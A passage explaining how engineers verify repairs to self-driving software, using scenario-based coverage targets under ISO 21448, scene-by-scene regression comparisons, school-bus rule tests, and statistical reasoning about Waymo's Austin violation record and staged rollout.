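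Abbaspour and colleagues describe how developers can turn an overall safety criterion under ISO 21448 into a separate target for each class of scenario, with a required coverage and statistical confidence level. For the orange SUV, one target could apply to snowy streets and others to similar subgroups, such as red SUVs, orange vans, wet streets and slightly different angles. Testing the similar subgroups matters because retraining may move an error to one of them instead of removing it. FCOS's label for the purple coupe changed within ten degrees, so a repair tested only at −80 degrees could leave the same error at −90.

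To check that a repair has not harmed older capabilities, engineers should run the old and new versions on the same scenes and compare the results scene by scene. If each version fails on 100 of 10,000 scenes, the failure rate is unchanged, but the new version may have fixed 60 old failures and introduced 60 new ones. If many of the new failures involve cyclists at dusk, the repair has probably created a new trigger.

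A change to a driving rule needs the same kind of check. Tests of the school-bus repair should include buses with active signals, parked buses with their signals off, and buses that the car has to make way for. If the tests included only buses with active signals, a car that never passes any school bus would get a perfect score, even though it would block the street behind a parked one.

Monitoring on the road can reveal causes that the tests left out, such as a remote worker's wrong answer. If violations in Austin had continued independently at 1.5 a week, the chance of two school weeks without one would have been only 5%. Showing that the rate had fallen by 90% would take about 20 school weeks without a violation. Roughly that many school weeks passed between the end of March and the opening of the query, so Waymo's record of no citations would be good evidence of a large improvement if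 citations reliably followed violations and its cars still met as many buses. Counting encounters with buses as well as violations would show whether the cars still met as many.

A staged release can help engineers separate the effect of a repair from changes in traffic, fleet size and reporting, because old and new software are on the road at the same time. Waymo installed its fix over 12 days, which allowed such a comparison in principle. But at the earlier rate, the whole Austin fleet would have committed only two or three violations in that time, too few to compare. Engineers would have needed to count a more frequent precursor, such as each time the software classified a stopped car as being in the bus's way.
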